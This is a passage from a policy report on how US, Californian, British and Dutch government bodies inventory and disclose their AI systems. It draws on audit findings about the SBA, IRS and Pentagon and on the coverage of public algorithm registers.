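The inspector general believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, although the inspector general noted that "the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". Bracken doesn't give the managers' reasoning. They may have argued, as Homeland Security did about ELITE, that staff review each flag and make the decision. But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting benefit fraud, and a government loan is similar to a benefit. SBA also could not easily rely on the exemption from the safeguards for voluntary pilots,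 because it would be hard to run a fraud check that suspects can opt out of.

SBA has a partial excuse for leaving the pilot out of its March inventory, which covered 2025. If the pilot began with the January 2026 contract, it may have been too new to include. That excuse was weaker by September, when the project was about eight months old and SBA had announced an expansion. OMB requires agencies to list pilots, and it had asked them to update their inventories around the April deadline for safeguards.

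SBA probably left the project off the list because nobody was responsible for adding new uses. It does not seem to have been hiding the project. Listing it would have taken little work, since OMB's risk questions do not apply to pilots, and in April officials had told GAO about a pilot, possibly the same one, to test whether AI could report fraud in SBA data.

The omission still made outside scrutiny harder. Homeland Security had to publish its reason for deciding that ELITE was not high-impact, and critics could dispute it. SBA's managers made a similar decision about a system that was not on any public list, so outsiders learned of it only because the inspector general asked.

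### What SBA had fixed by late 2026

SBA's main achievement was creating an inventory. On its inventory page, last updated on March 12, SBA (2026) offers a single spreadsheet for 2025 and describes it as the full inventory. Bracken reports that the inspector general credited SBA with "initial steps" toward OMB's requirements.

Much of the rest was unfinished at the end of September. SBA had not finalized a policy on generative AI or an AI strategy, which OMB had wanted from large agencies a year earlier. It had no working process for identifying high-impact uses. It had not convened its AI governance board, although officials had told GAO in April that an AI governance council was helping to run the pilots. The two may be different bodies, or the council may have existed formally but done little.

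One of the inspector general's six recommendations was to create and follow a process for collecting AI uses from the whole agency. SBA had told GAO that it set up such a process in 2024, so either the process had lapsed or it had never worked properly. SBA agreed to all six recommendations, and the inspector general classed them as resolved, which means the two sides agree on what to do. The inspector general will close them when SBA supplies evidence that it has done the work.

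### The IRS's list

The IRS compiled its first public list, of ten AI uses, in August 2022 to comply with the reporting requirement. It then created an internal inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025, according to GAO (GAO-26-107522). About 100 were for improving internal operations or detecting fraud and unpaid tax. Another 24 were for taxpayer services, mostly chatbots and automated phone lines, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. The IRS had begun two-thirds of the 126 uses since June 2022.

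In December 2024 the IRS published 49 AI uses, while its internal list had 107. In June 2025 it classed 65 of its 126 uses as exempt from publication because they were sensitive, were research projects, or both, which left 61 it could publish.

FedScoop counted 61 IRS uses in the inventory that Treasury published in January 2026, the same number as in June. GAO found only 25 of the June uses on the January list, so the matching totals don't show that the IRS published everything it could. The other 36 on the January list were presumably new, or uses that the IRS had earlier classed as exempt. Officials said that some of the June uses were withheld at the request of Treasury or the staff responsible for them. Some others had probably ended.

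GAO then published a supplement to the audit describing 57 of the June uses that it says could be made public, so at least 32 of them were not on Treasury's January list. The public learned more about many IRS systems from GAO than from the inventory.

The quality of the entries was mixed. GAO found at least one problem in 62 of them:

- More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.
- Nearly 10% lacked a status, such as active or paused, or a stage of development.
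- At least 10% did not name all the IRS units involved.
- Some entries combined uses that GAO thought should be separate.

The 62 equal about half the active total, but GAO also included inactive entries when checking for missing statuses, so the true share is probably a little lower. OMB's form also caused some of the trouble, because the 2024 version had a single field for both purpose and benefits. Officials expected the separate field in the 2025 form to fix the missing benefits.

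The IRS disputed GAO's view of the combined entries. In one, a model built to choose tax returns for research audits was now also used to choose returns for enforcement audits in two other units. The IRS said this was one use because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries, since each unit deals with different taxpayers and the risks may differ. GAO's approach would be more useful for oversight, because someone has to decide for each setting whether the model is high-impact. But it would also increase the IRS's total number of entries, even if the agency added no new AI.

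The IRS was often slow to add new uses to its inventory. In November 2022 the IRS began work on software to identify employees who might be security threats, but it did not list the software until June 2025. Another 43 uses began before the first public list in August 2022 but did not appear on the internal list until 2023 or later.

The IRS's criminal investigators had several AI tools for gathering information online, but none was in the June inventory. The investigators said that OMB's 2024 rules were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing these might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that they submit brief entries to the main list and keep the details in a separate one. The investigators planned to add seven uses.

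The IRS also left out AI used by ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. Officials managing the contract did not know that the company was using AI. Such omissions could be common, since about 80% of the listed uses involved contractors and the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. Staff said keyword searches could miss some contracts, because many describe the result the agency wants and not the technology. GAO pointed out that the IRS already had software, listed in its AI inventory, for searching the full text of contracts.

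Staff cuts made these problems worse. The team that manages the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025. It stopped checking each entry for quality and began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and an office. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is sensible for a small team, because someone can follow up on a partial entry later, but it means the number of entries can look complete even when a lot of information is missing.

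### What auditors could do with an imperfect list

Despite the internal inventory's faults, GAO was able to work from it. The auditors sorted the entries by purpose, looked for AI uses that seemed to do the same job, and interviewed the staff responsible. They found at least six uses for extracting data from paper tax forms, from different vendors and spread across five parts of the agency. They also found two tools for modernizing old computer code and two for spotting audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in charge of one of the audit tools said they might have avoided the cost of building it if they had known about the other sooner.

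By September 2025 the IRS had retired two of the paper-form tools and both of the code tools. The inventory let GAO see the overlap, but the retirements may well have happened without it, because Treasury's chief information officer had already paused the IRS's modernization projects and begun reassessing them.

GAO also compared entries with technical documents and checked whether dates were consistent. In fall 2024 it noticed errors in some of the deployment dates that the IRS was using to schedule reviews ahead of an OMB deadline. GAO told the IRS, which corrected the dates and reordered some of the reviews. No AI system changed as a direct result, so the case does not meet the strict test for action.

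The auditors also identified two fraud tools that make a decision without human review. One pauses a tax refund when the return may involve identity theft, and an employee looks at the case afterwards. The other decides whether to provide relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged as at risk. OMB dropped its question about human involvement from the 2025 form, so future auditors may have to find such systems some other way.

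The IRS inventory was much less useful for finding the tools it left out. GAO learned about ID.me during a separate audit of identity checks, and about the investigators' tools from other documents and interviews. But having a list let GAO quickly confirm that these tools were missing from it. The IRS has since started adding two entries for ID.me. SBA had no public list to check, and its internal list had no records behind it and nobody who could explain it.

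GAO mostly relied on the IRS's internal list. An outsider with only the public entries would have missed many of the uses. The internal list grew out of the IRS's effort to comply with the public reporting requirement, so the mandate helped the auditors learn about uses that the public entries left out.

The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include full quality checks on entries, a search of existing contracts, better coordination to avoid duplicate systems and a plan for replacing lost AI skills. In April 2026 GAO listed all eight as open and expected an update from the IRS in the fall.

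In February 2026, while reviewing GAO's draft report, the IRS issued a new AI policy that explains when AI from contractors and AI for law enforcement must go on the list. GAO narrowed one of its recommendations as a result. The draft may have influenced the policy's wording, but the IRS would probably have issued a new version anyway, because it had to add the requirements of Treasury's December 2025 compliance plan.

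### Checks on high-impact models

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a narrower review on September 28, 2026, of how the agency checks the data behind high-impact AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the auditors looked at documents for five use cases. One had detailed records of how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation.

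Managers said staff had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting or standardizing them. That may be true, but without records, neither the auditors nor a new employee can tell what staff tested or whether the data were good enough. An official could also truthfully choose "yes" from OMB's menu on testing without any records to support the answer. Five cases are too few, however, to say much about the whole agency.

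The high-impact label gives an inspector general a short list of systems to examine first, which is much easier than choosing from 126. But auditors who rely on the label will miss systems that an agency has classified too low or not listed at all. SBA did not list its fraud pilot, and the pilot's managers said it was not high-impact.

The IRS agreed to standardize its data checks and told the inspector general that it had already done so. It also agreed to follow OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI and said it would complete impact assessments of its deployed systems by November 2026. That is about seven months after OMB's deadline for complying or switching the systems off. Bracken does not mention a waiver or any system that the IRS stopped using.

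## The Department of Defense

The IRS and the Small Business Administration kept poor lists, but they had to publish them. Congress exempted the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, from the inventory law, so the government's 2025 list of 3,611 AI uses leaves out the largest federal department.

The exemption covers the whole department, including work that is not secret. Veterans Affairs has to list software that helps read scans in its hospitals, but a military hospital using the same product does not have to. GAO's July 2025 study of generative AI covered 12 agencies but could draw on inventories from only 11 because of the exemption.

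The department is probably exempt because much of its AI is sensitive and because it already answers to Congress through its own channels. The annual defense authorization act sets military policy and orders reports on particular subjects. The number of reports Congress requires from the department grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). Committees also order inventories and ask GAO for audits. The committees see the results first, and often nobody else does. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, Congress kept "police patrol" oversight of the military, in which it looks for problems itself, but not "fire alarm" oversight, in which citizens and interest groups alert it to problems.

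A framework that accompanied President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems must now write a new governance policy, which may or may not include an inventory.

### An inventory for committees only

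In December 2020, in a statement accompanying a spending act, Congress gave the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center 120 days to send an inventory of all of the department's AI activities to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The inventory had to list each program's budget line, planned funding, and industry or academic partners.

The 120 days ended on April 26, 2021, and the center delivered its report that month, either on time or a few days late. This was six months before the first template for civilian agencies. The center had a short deadline, one office responsible for the work, and readers who control its budget.

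The inventory contained 685 budget accounts that included AI, of which the department's existing information technology budget had identified only 135. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives 215 projects for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defense organizations, which leaves about 230 for the Army.

The center told Congress that the list was incomplete. It left out classified work and anything paid for from operations and maintenance funds, and the center could not estimate how much that was. The center also could not total the department's AI spending, because AI has no budget line of its own and is usually part of some larger system. GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations for its March 2022 review and found no consistent definition of AI or way to track it.

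The public knows all this only through GAO. The department marked the inventory as controlled information, a label for unclassified material that is not for release. GAO had to write two versions of its review, a sensitive one in February 2022 and a public one in March. The public version omits how the center built the inventory and how it planned to fill the gaps, so outsiders can't judge whether 685 was a good count.

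### What became of GAO's 2022 recommendations

A provision in a House Armed Services Committee report had prompted GAO's review. Besides the inventory, the auditors assessed nine of the department's AI strategies and plans. All nine included goals, but none fully described the resources needed to meet them, the risks, or the outside factors that could interfere. This was partly because the 2018 memo directing the military services to write AI plans did not specify what the plans should include.

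GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. According to SOFX, the department had not fully carried out any by late 2023. By August 2026, GAO had closed six as implemented.

| What GAO recommended | Status | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI strategies comprehensive | Implemented | Issued a new strategy in November 2023 |
| Review the strategy periodically | Implemented | Wrote guidance describing a yearly review |
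| Plan the work needed for a full AI inventory | Implemented | Gave OMB a roadmap after President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Set outcomes and performance measures | Implemented | Put goals in the strategy and a process for measures in the guidance |
| Plan the rollout of a shared platform for building AI | Implemented | Supplied a roadmap, then dropped the platform for alternatives |
| Adopt common AI terms | Implemented | Issued a memo on terminology in September 2023 |
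| Define who does what when organizations collaborate on AI | Open | Expects to finish by April 2027 |

Six of the seven recommendations to the department have been closed, a far better rate than the four of 35 that GAO has confirmed from its audit of civilian agencies. But most of these recommendations needed only a one-time document, not a correct yearly inventory, and none of the six closures involved correcting an AI system.

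GAO's closing a recommendation as "implemented" also does not always show that the underlying problem was solved. GAO closed the terminology recommendation because of the 2023 memo, but it reported in its notes on a later audit of the department's AI workforce that the department's plans still use inconsistent terms. GAO lists two of that audit's three recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. The inventory recommendation asked for a plan, and GAO closed it after receiving one. The center had intended to meet the remaining congressional requirements by August 2022, but GAO's closing note does not record a complete inventory.

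### The October 2026 review

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for another review in the report on its 2025 defense bill. GAO published the review, GAO-27-107837, on October 14, 2026, after two years of work. It covers Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy.

Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), they were still seeking information and thought the true number was probably higher. It very likely was, since NASA alone listed 425 uses for 2025. The department's earlier figure of 685 counted budget accounts rather than uses, so the drop to 378 does not mean it cut back. Five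 years after the first inventory, the department still had no complete count of its AI uses.

The AI office is also short of oversight staff. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist. Three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. In August 2025, the department had moved the office down a level, so it now reports to an under secretary instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

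Coordination had also lapsed. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and defense agencies are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four defense organizations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, quotes GAO's warning that the council, which still has no charter, "is at risk of lapsing again". In April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

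GAO tried to find out what this meant for actual systems by surveying ten defense organizations about one AI use each, in the summer of 2025. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to. The answers about the systems themselves were weaker:

- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
- Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks.
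- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

Ten cases are too few to show how common these gaps are. The evidence supports the headline of NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), but not much more. The survey also took place in the last months of the council's lapse, so it may reflect a low point for the department. However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made speed the priority, and the oversight office did not get more staff to keep up.

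GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed to both by email.

### Asking Congress to step in

In an unusual third request, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

GAO can only make recommendations to agencies, but Congress controls their funding and legal authority. Congress can write a recommendation into law, set a deadline, or withhold funds until the work is done. When GAO asks Congress to take such a step, it calls the request a matter for congressional consideration. Congress does not have to act on the request or respond.

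The history of the collaboration recommendation explains why GAO resorted to this. The department accepted the recommendation in March 2022. In September 2024, officials promised a charter for the AI office by October, followed by a directive on everyone's roles. The charter came out in November. The directive had still not appeared by August 2025, when the department reorganized the office and needed to rewrite the charter. The estimated completion date is now April 2027, five years after the department accepted the recommendation. A third set of recommendations on the same subject would probably have met similar delays.

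Congress has some reason to wait, because the department has promised to finish most of this work by spring 2027 and a law might take nearly as long. The request was also poorly timed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defense authorization act on June 5, and the Senate committee had approved a draft by July. GAO published in October, so members would have to add the instruction during final negotiations or hold it for the following year's act.

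### The report on autonomous weapons

A legal deadline for reports does not guarantee better oversight either, as the department's reporting on autonomous weapons shows. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on them, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding, with some exceptions. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

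The department updated the directive in January 2023, and officials were then "tight-lipped" about which weapons had been reviewed under it, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). Congress responded with section 1066 of the 2025 defense authorization act, which AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces as *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The provision requires separate lists of weapons approved, excused from review, under review and not approved, with dates for the first two. It is much more specific than the civilian inventory law.

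The first report was due on December 31, 2025, but there is no public record that the department delivered it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which analysts updated almost three months after the deadline, describes the requirement but does not mention a delivery. The public therefore cannot tell whether the department sent the report on time, late or not at all. The second report is due at the end of December 2026.

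Congress required the report to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, which DefenseScoop considered notable for public transparency. But unclassified reports are not always made public, as the 2021 inventory showed. Section 1066 does not require publication and guarantees the report only to the defense committees.

No public action can be traced to the report. Congress tightened the rules in the 2026 defense authorization act, but that became law in December 2025, before the first report was due. According to AGORA, the department must now notify the committees of each waiver, with its rationale and expected duration, and list any weapon for which it waived legal review.

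Senators have kept asking for information since then. In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive, and Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would require reports on autonomous weapons every six months and make the department publish its testing standards online. The Senate's draft of the next defense act would require the department to report incidents involving these weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senators might be asking because the first report was missing or thin, or because it was good and they wanted more.

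The 2026 act requires the department to create a steering committee on the future of AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The committee's report to Congress, due on January 31, 2027, will be another test of whether mandated reports improve oversight.

### The argument over closed reports

The department has good reasons not to publish some of this. A list of approved autonomous weapons would show an enemy what to prepare for, and a list of those that failed review would point to what the United States can't yet do. Waiver dates could reveal which needs are urgent. Even entries that are harmless alone can be useful to an enemy when combined. Gallego, a critic of the rushed update, worries that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents, which would be easier if they knew which systems to target. Closed reports can also be franker, because an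 official is more likely to admit to a committee than on a website that a weapon failed its tests.

The objection is that oversight then depends on a few readers. If committee members are busy, or prefer not to embarrass a president of their own party, nobody else can take up the report. A journalist can't compare it with contracts, as critics compared Homeland Security's entries with leaks and court records, and a soldier who saw a system go wrong can't check whether the department told Congress. Committee members also have limited time. If each of the 1,400 reports came due once a year, Congress would receive more than five every working day. The department now uses AI to help write them, and Fortune reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, says this has greatly cut the time they take. That may bring more reports in on time, but it also makes boilerplate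 easier to produce, and committees have no more time to read it.

Even lawmakers who criticize the military's use of AI accept some secrecy. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports on an October letter from Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees. They cited a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children as an example of AI misuse, though AI's part in it is disputed. They argued that Americans have a right to know, but requested a closed-door briefing.

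The security argument is much weaker for basic facts about the reporting itself. Publishing a report's delivery date would not help an enemy, and neither would publishing most of what a military payroll office could list in a civilian-style inventory. At present, the public depends on the committees to learn even the date. In autumn 2025, the top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the department for documents on its strikes against boats in the Caribbean, a matter unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Key Senate Lawmakers Demand Legal Basis for Boat Strikes* (2025) reports that the department had not supplied them. The public learned this because the two leaders released a statement and their letters. The committees' leaders do not appear to have made a similar statement about the autonomous weapons report.

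## Public registers in California, Britain and the Netherlands

The Pentagon reports on its AI to a few congressional committees, and the public sees little of what it reports. California, Britain and the Netherlands publish lists of government AI systems, but each lets agencies decide which of their own systems belong on the list. A short list could mean that the government uses little risky AI, or that officials have decided most of it doesn't qualify.

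A coverage rate, which is the number of systems on the register divided by the number that should be there, distinguishes between these possibilities. The register supplies only the numerator, so the denominator has to come from another source. For Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose rate was about 55% in 2024, the denominator came from a lawsuit.

### California reports none

In October 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), which requires the Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department must send the results directly to committees of the Legislature. The federal inventory law does not provide for direct reporting to lawmakers.

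The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) was the first of these reports. The department emailed 204 agencies, and 198 (97%) replied. None reported a high-risk system. The response rate doesn't show how many high-risk systems went unreported, because an agency that wrongly answered "no" counts the same as one that answered correctly.

The news site CalMatters (2025) quickly named two likely omissions. The corrections department uses the COMPAS algorithm to score people in prison, and critics have reported that the algorithm is racially biased. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used fraud-scoring tools from Thomson Reuters. Over Christmas 2020, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people after the tools scored them, and the state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The department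 refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the tools, saying the answer could help criminals.

Legislative staff had also assumed otherwise. A bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan would have made agencies assess the risks of algorithms that make consequential decisions about people, and three staff analyses put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It is hard to see how the assessments could cost that much if there was nothing to assess, though the bill may have covered more systems, or future ones.

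### The definition and who applied it

California defines an automated decision system as a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The definition covers only processes whose output materially affects people and which officials use to "assist or replace" their own discretion. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

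As written, this is broader than the "principal basis" test in the US federal rules, because a score only has to assist the decision. COMPAS seems to fit easily, since it produces a score that prison counselors use and criminal justice is on the list. The employment department had a better argument for exclusion, since the list leaves out unemployment benefits. But the word "including" suggests that the six areas are examples, and losing an income at Christmas is surely a significant effect.

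The law's wording only partly explains why agencies reported no high-risk systems, because the agencies also decided how to apply it. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that "I only know what they report back up to us". An official could tell the department that a score was only one factor among several, and nobody was responsible for challenging that claim.

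Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research surveillance and privacy, asked for the records behind the report. They write in a CalMatters guest commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), that the state sent them one spreadsheet with "no" in every row of the column on whether each agency used such a system.

### California reports six

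The second report came out in June 2026. In the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), four of 182 agencies reported high-risk systems, six of them in use:

- COMPAS, which the corrections department uses to choose rehabilitation programs
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release
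- a parole system that recommends penalties for violations and whether to discharge someone from parole
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in California State University exams
- Turnitin's AI detector, which the university uses on student essays
- the Thomson Reuters fraud tool

The journalists were therefore right about both candidates. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, the corrections department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade, so it was already in use when the state reported no high-risk AI.

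The Department of Technology attributes the change to its more thorough review, which included interviews with agencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because it interviewed only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so some agencies must have changed their answers before the interviews. The survey instructions may have been clearer, or a year of press coverage may have made officials at the corrections and employment departments reluctant to answer "no" again. The report contains no explanation for the changed answers.

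The review's design also made it much better at removing systems than at finding them. Agencies put forward 15 systems and, after reassessment, withdrew seven with the Department of Technology's agreement. Most of the withdrawals look right. The transportation department's two were research tools that make no decisions about individuals, another was cybersecurity software, and the California Science Center had switched off the relevant features of its system. The rehabilitation department's analysis of case data is harder to judge. The agency says it is only a compilation of data and therefore exempt, but the published rationale doesn't include enough information to check that. The Department of Technology let agencies add systems after the deadline, but it describes no search of contracts or budgets for unreported systems.

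The entries are more informative than many federal ones. The corrections department discloses that anyone who gets the top score of 5 on the Static Risk Assessment is barred from two programs that prepare people for release, and faces stricter parole supervision. It also discloses that it can't change an automated score, so anyone who thinks theirs is wrong has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The university admits that outside studies have found false positives in AI detection, especially for people who are not native English speakers. These entries are detailed enough for a legislator to ask either agency a pointed question.

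The employment department's entry is weaker. It names the tool that the department had refused to discuss a year earlier, which is an improvement. But it describes the check for bias only as a plan to investigate if staff detect any, and it doesn't give an error rate or the number of claims flagged. It also omits the 2020 pause, the best available evidence of how much damage a wrong flag can do.

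No record shows an agency changing any of the six systems because of the inventory. In October 2025 the university did drop a customized chatbot for screening job applications, but its entry doesn't include a reason.

No independent count of California's systems exists yet, so coverage rates can only be rough. The first inventory's rate was zero, because it listed no systems and should have listed at least COMPAS. For the second, Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that they think agencies should have reported. One is an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health program for those with low incomes. If both qualify, the inventory covers at most six of eight systems, or 75%. The true rate is probably lower, because two researchers working from public information are unlikely to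 have found everything.

The law also doesn't cover the courts, the University of California, school districts or local governments, including local police. CalMatters reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders. That tool won't appear in the inventory, even if the state checks the answers carefully.

### Britain's transparency records

Britain asks for a record of each tool instead of a yearly list. The government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It is a template in which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records on its website. The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it mandatory for central government.

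The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence" on a decision that affects them. Under the policy, a tool that only sorts or scores cases can have significant influence, so a department can't leave a tool out just because a human makes the final decision.

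The policy also covers pilots, and when a department retires a tool, it must mark the record as retired. The Ministry of Defence, unlike the Pentagon, has to comply and was in the first phase. Departments may withhold anything they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, but withholding a whole record is meant to be rare. Local councils and police forces don't have to publish.

Public bodies published only seven records in the voluntary period, according to *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* by Public Law Project, a legal charity. The Home Office, which handles immigration, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had published none. The charity had started its own register of government algorithms.

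Few records appeared in 2024, the year the standard became mandatory. When the Guardian asked why in November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, conceded that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. *How is AI being used in UK government*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the exchange and his department's reply that more records would follow shortly. One reason for the delay is that the government did not publish the scope policy until December 17, ten months after the mandate. Until then, departments had no final rule on which tools and information to include.

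### Parliament's questions

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, took up the issue at a hearing on January 30, 2025. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) reported that the government had published ten new records two days earlier. Officials had been promising records since November, so the hearing may have affected only the timing.

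At the hearing Sarah Munby, the technology department's most senior official, accepted that "there's more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. In a survey covered by the same article, only eight of 32 public bodies said they always or usually complied with the standard.

In March the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) criticized the low number of records, 33 as of January, and warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. It doubted whether the technology department had enough leverage over other departments and asked for a letter within six months on how well those departments were complying.

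The government agreed, but set itself a target of January 2026, ten months after the report. It also made two more useful commitments in its formal reply that June, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025). Departments would publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool they had identified as of March 2025. When the technology department reviews digital spending that involves AI and exceeds certain thresholds, it now checks whether the buyer is following the standard.

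Munby's department wrote to the committee on November 18, 2025, according to the list of documents on UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) page. The promised records followed in December. The Government Digital Service, the technology department's digital unit, reports in *Working in the open* that departments had published records for all the tools on the March list.

The number of records rose quickly once departments began publishing:

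- In February 2025, the privacy campaigners behind Big Brother Watch's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025) counted 47 in an article that Computer Weekly carried.
- On May 8, 2025, the total was 59, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).
- In spring 2026 it was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.
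- By August 2026 it was 136, from 73 public bodies, according to Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, a research group's analysis of every published record.

In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament on November 28, 2025 that "over 36" records had been published, although the digital unit had reported 59 six months earlier. The unit's May post also mentions 26 recent records from central government and ten from local and devolved bodies, which add up to 36, so whoever drafted the answer may have used the wrong number. "Over 36" was literally true, but a member of Parliament who relied on it would have thought that the mandate had stalled.

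In this case, parliamentary scrutiny probably sped up reporting. In May 2025 the digital unit was planning to complete the records "over the next year". A month later, in its reply to the committee, the government gave a firm date, and departments met it. The committee obtained more records, but neither the government's progress report nor the committee's documents include an example of a department correcting or withdrawing a tool because someone had read its record. In March 2026 the digital unit evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. This is reasonable to measure because building trust is one of the standard's stated aims, but people can come to trust a tool that still makes mistakes.

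### How complete is the British register?

The digital unit overstates the coverage of the December records when it writes that they give "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. Departments covered 100% of the tools they had themselves identified by March 2025. That figure leaves out arm's-length bodies, the public agencies that run many services at some distance from ministers. It also leaves out tools that departments adopted after March, and any that officials overlooked or wrongly thought were out of scope. The unit does not state how many tools departments had identified.

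The register's coverage can be checked against an outside count of AI uses only at the start of the period. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (March 2024), by the National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, found 74 AI uses already deployed among the public bodies that answered its survey. The register held seven records at about that time, so its coverage was roughly 9%.

This comparison is crude. The 74 includes internal tools that don't need a record, because auditors asked about all deployed AI. It may also omit systems that do need one, because not every public body answered the survey and the standard also covers complex statistical models that a respondent might not call AI. Even if only half of the 74 needed a record, the rate would have been 19%.

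The same denominator doesn't work for 2026. Dividing the 136 records by the 74 uses counted in the survey gives 184%, because departments have adopted more tools since 2024 and the register and the survey count different things. Measuring whether coverage is improving requires repeating an independent count with the same questions.

The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, from an Australian research center on automated decisions, reports that many high-risk systems known to British civil society groups were still missing from the register in 2025. Tesseract's leading publishers are the technology department and the Department for Work and Pensions, with six records each, followed by four bodies with five each, including the Money and Pensions Service, which gives people financial guidance. It is odd that the Home Office, which runs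 the border, visas and asylum, is not among these six bodies. It may have few tools in scope, or good grounds for withholding some, but outsiders can't tell without an independent count.

### The Dutch audit

The Dutch government opened its public algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority had used a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Ministries, agencies and municipalities can add entries to the register. In its guidance, the government asks them to start with high-risk AI and other algorithms that directly affect people, but no national law requires them to register anything.

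In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. For its October 2024 report, *Focus on AI in central government*, it surveyed central government organizations about all of their AI systems. Seventy organizations reported a total of 433 systems that they were using or trying out.

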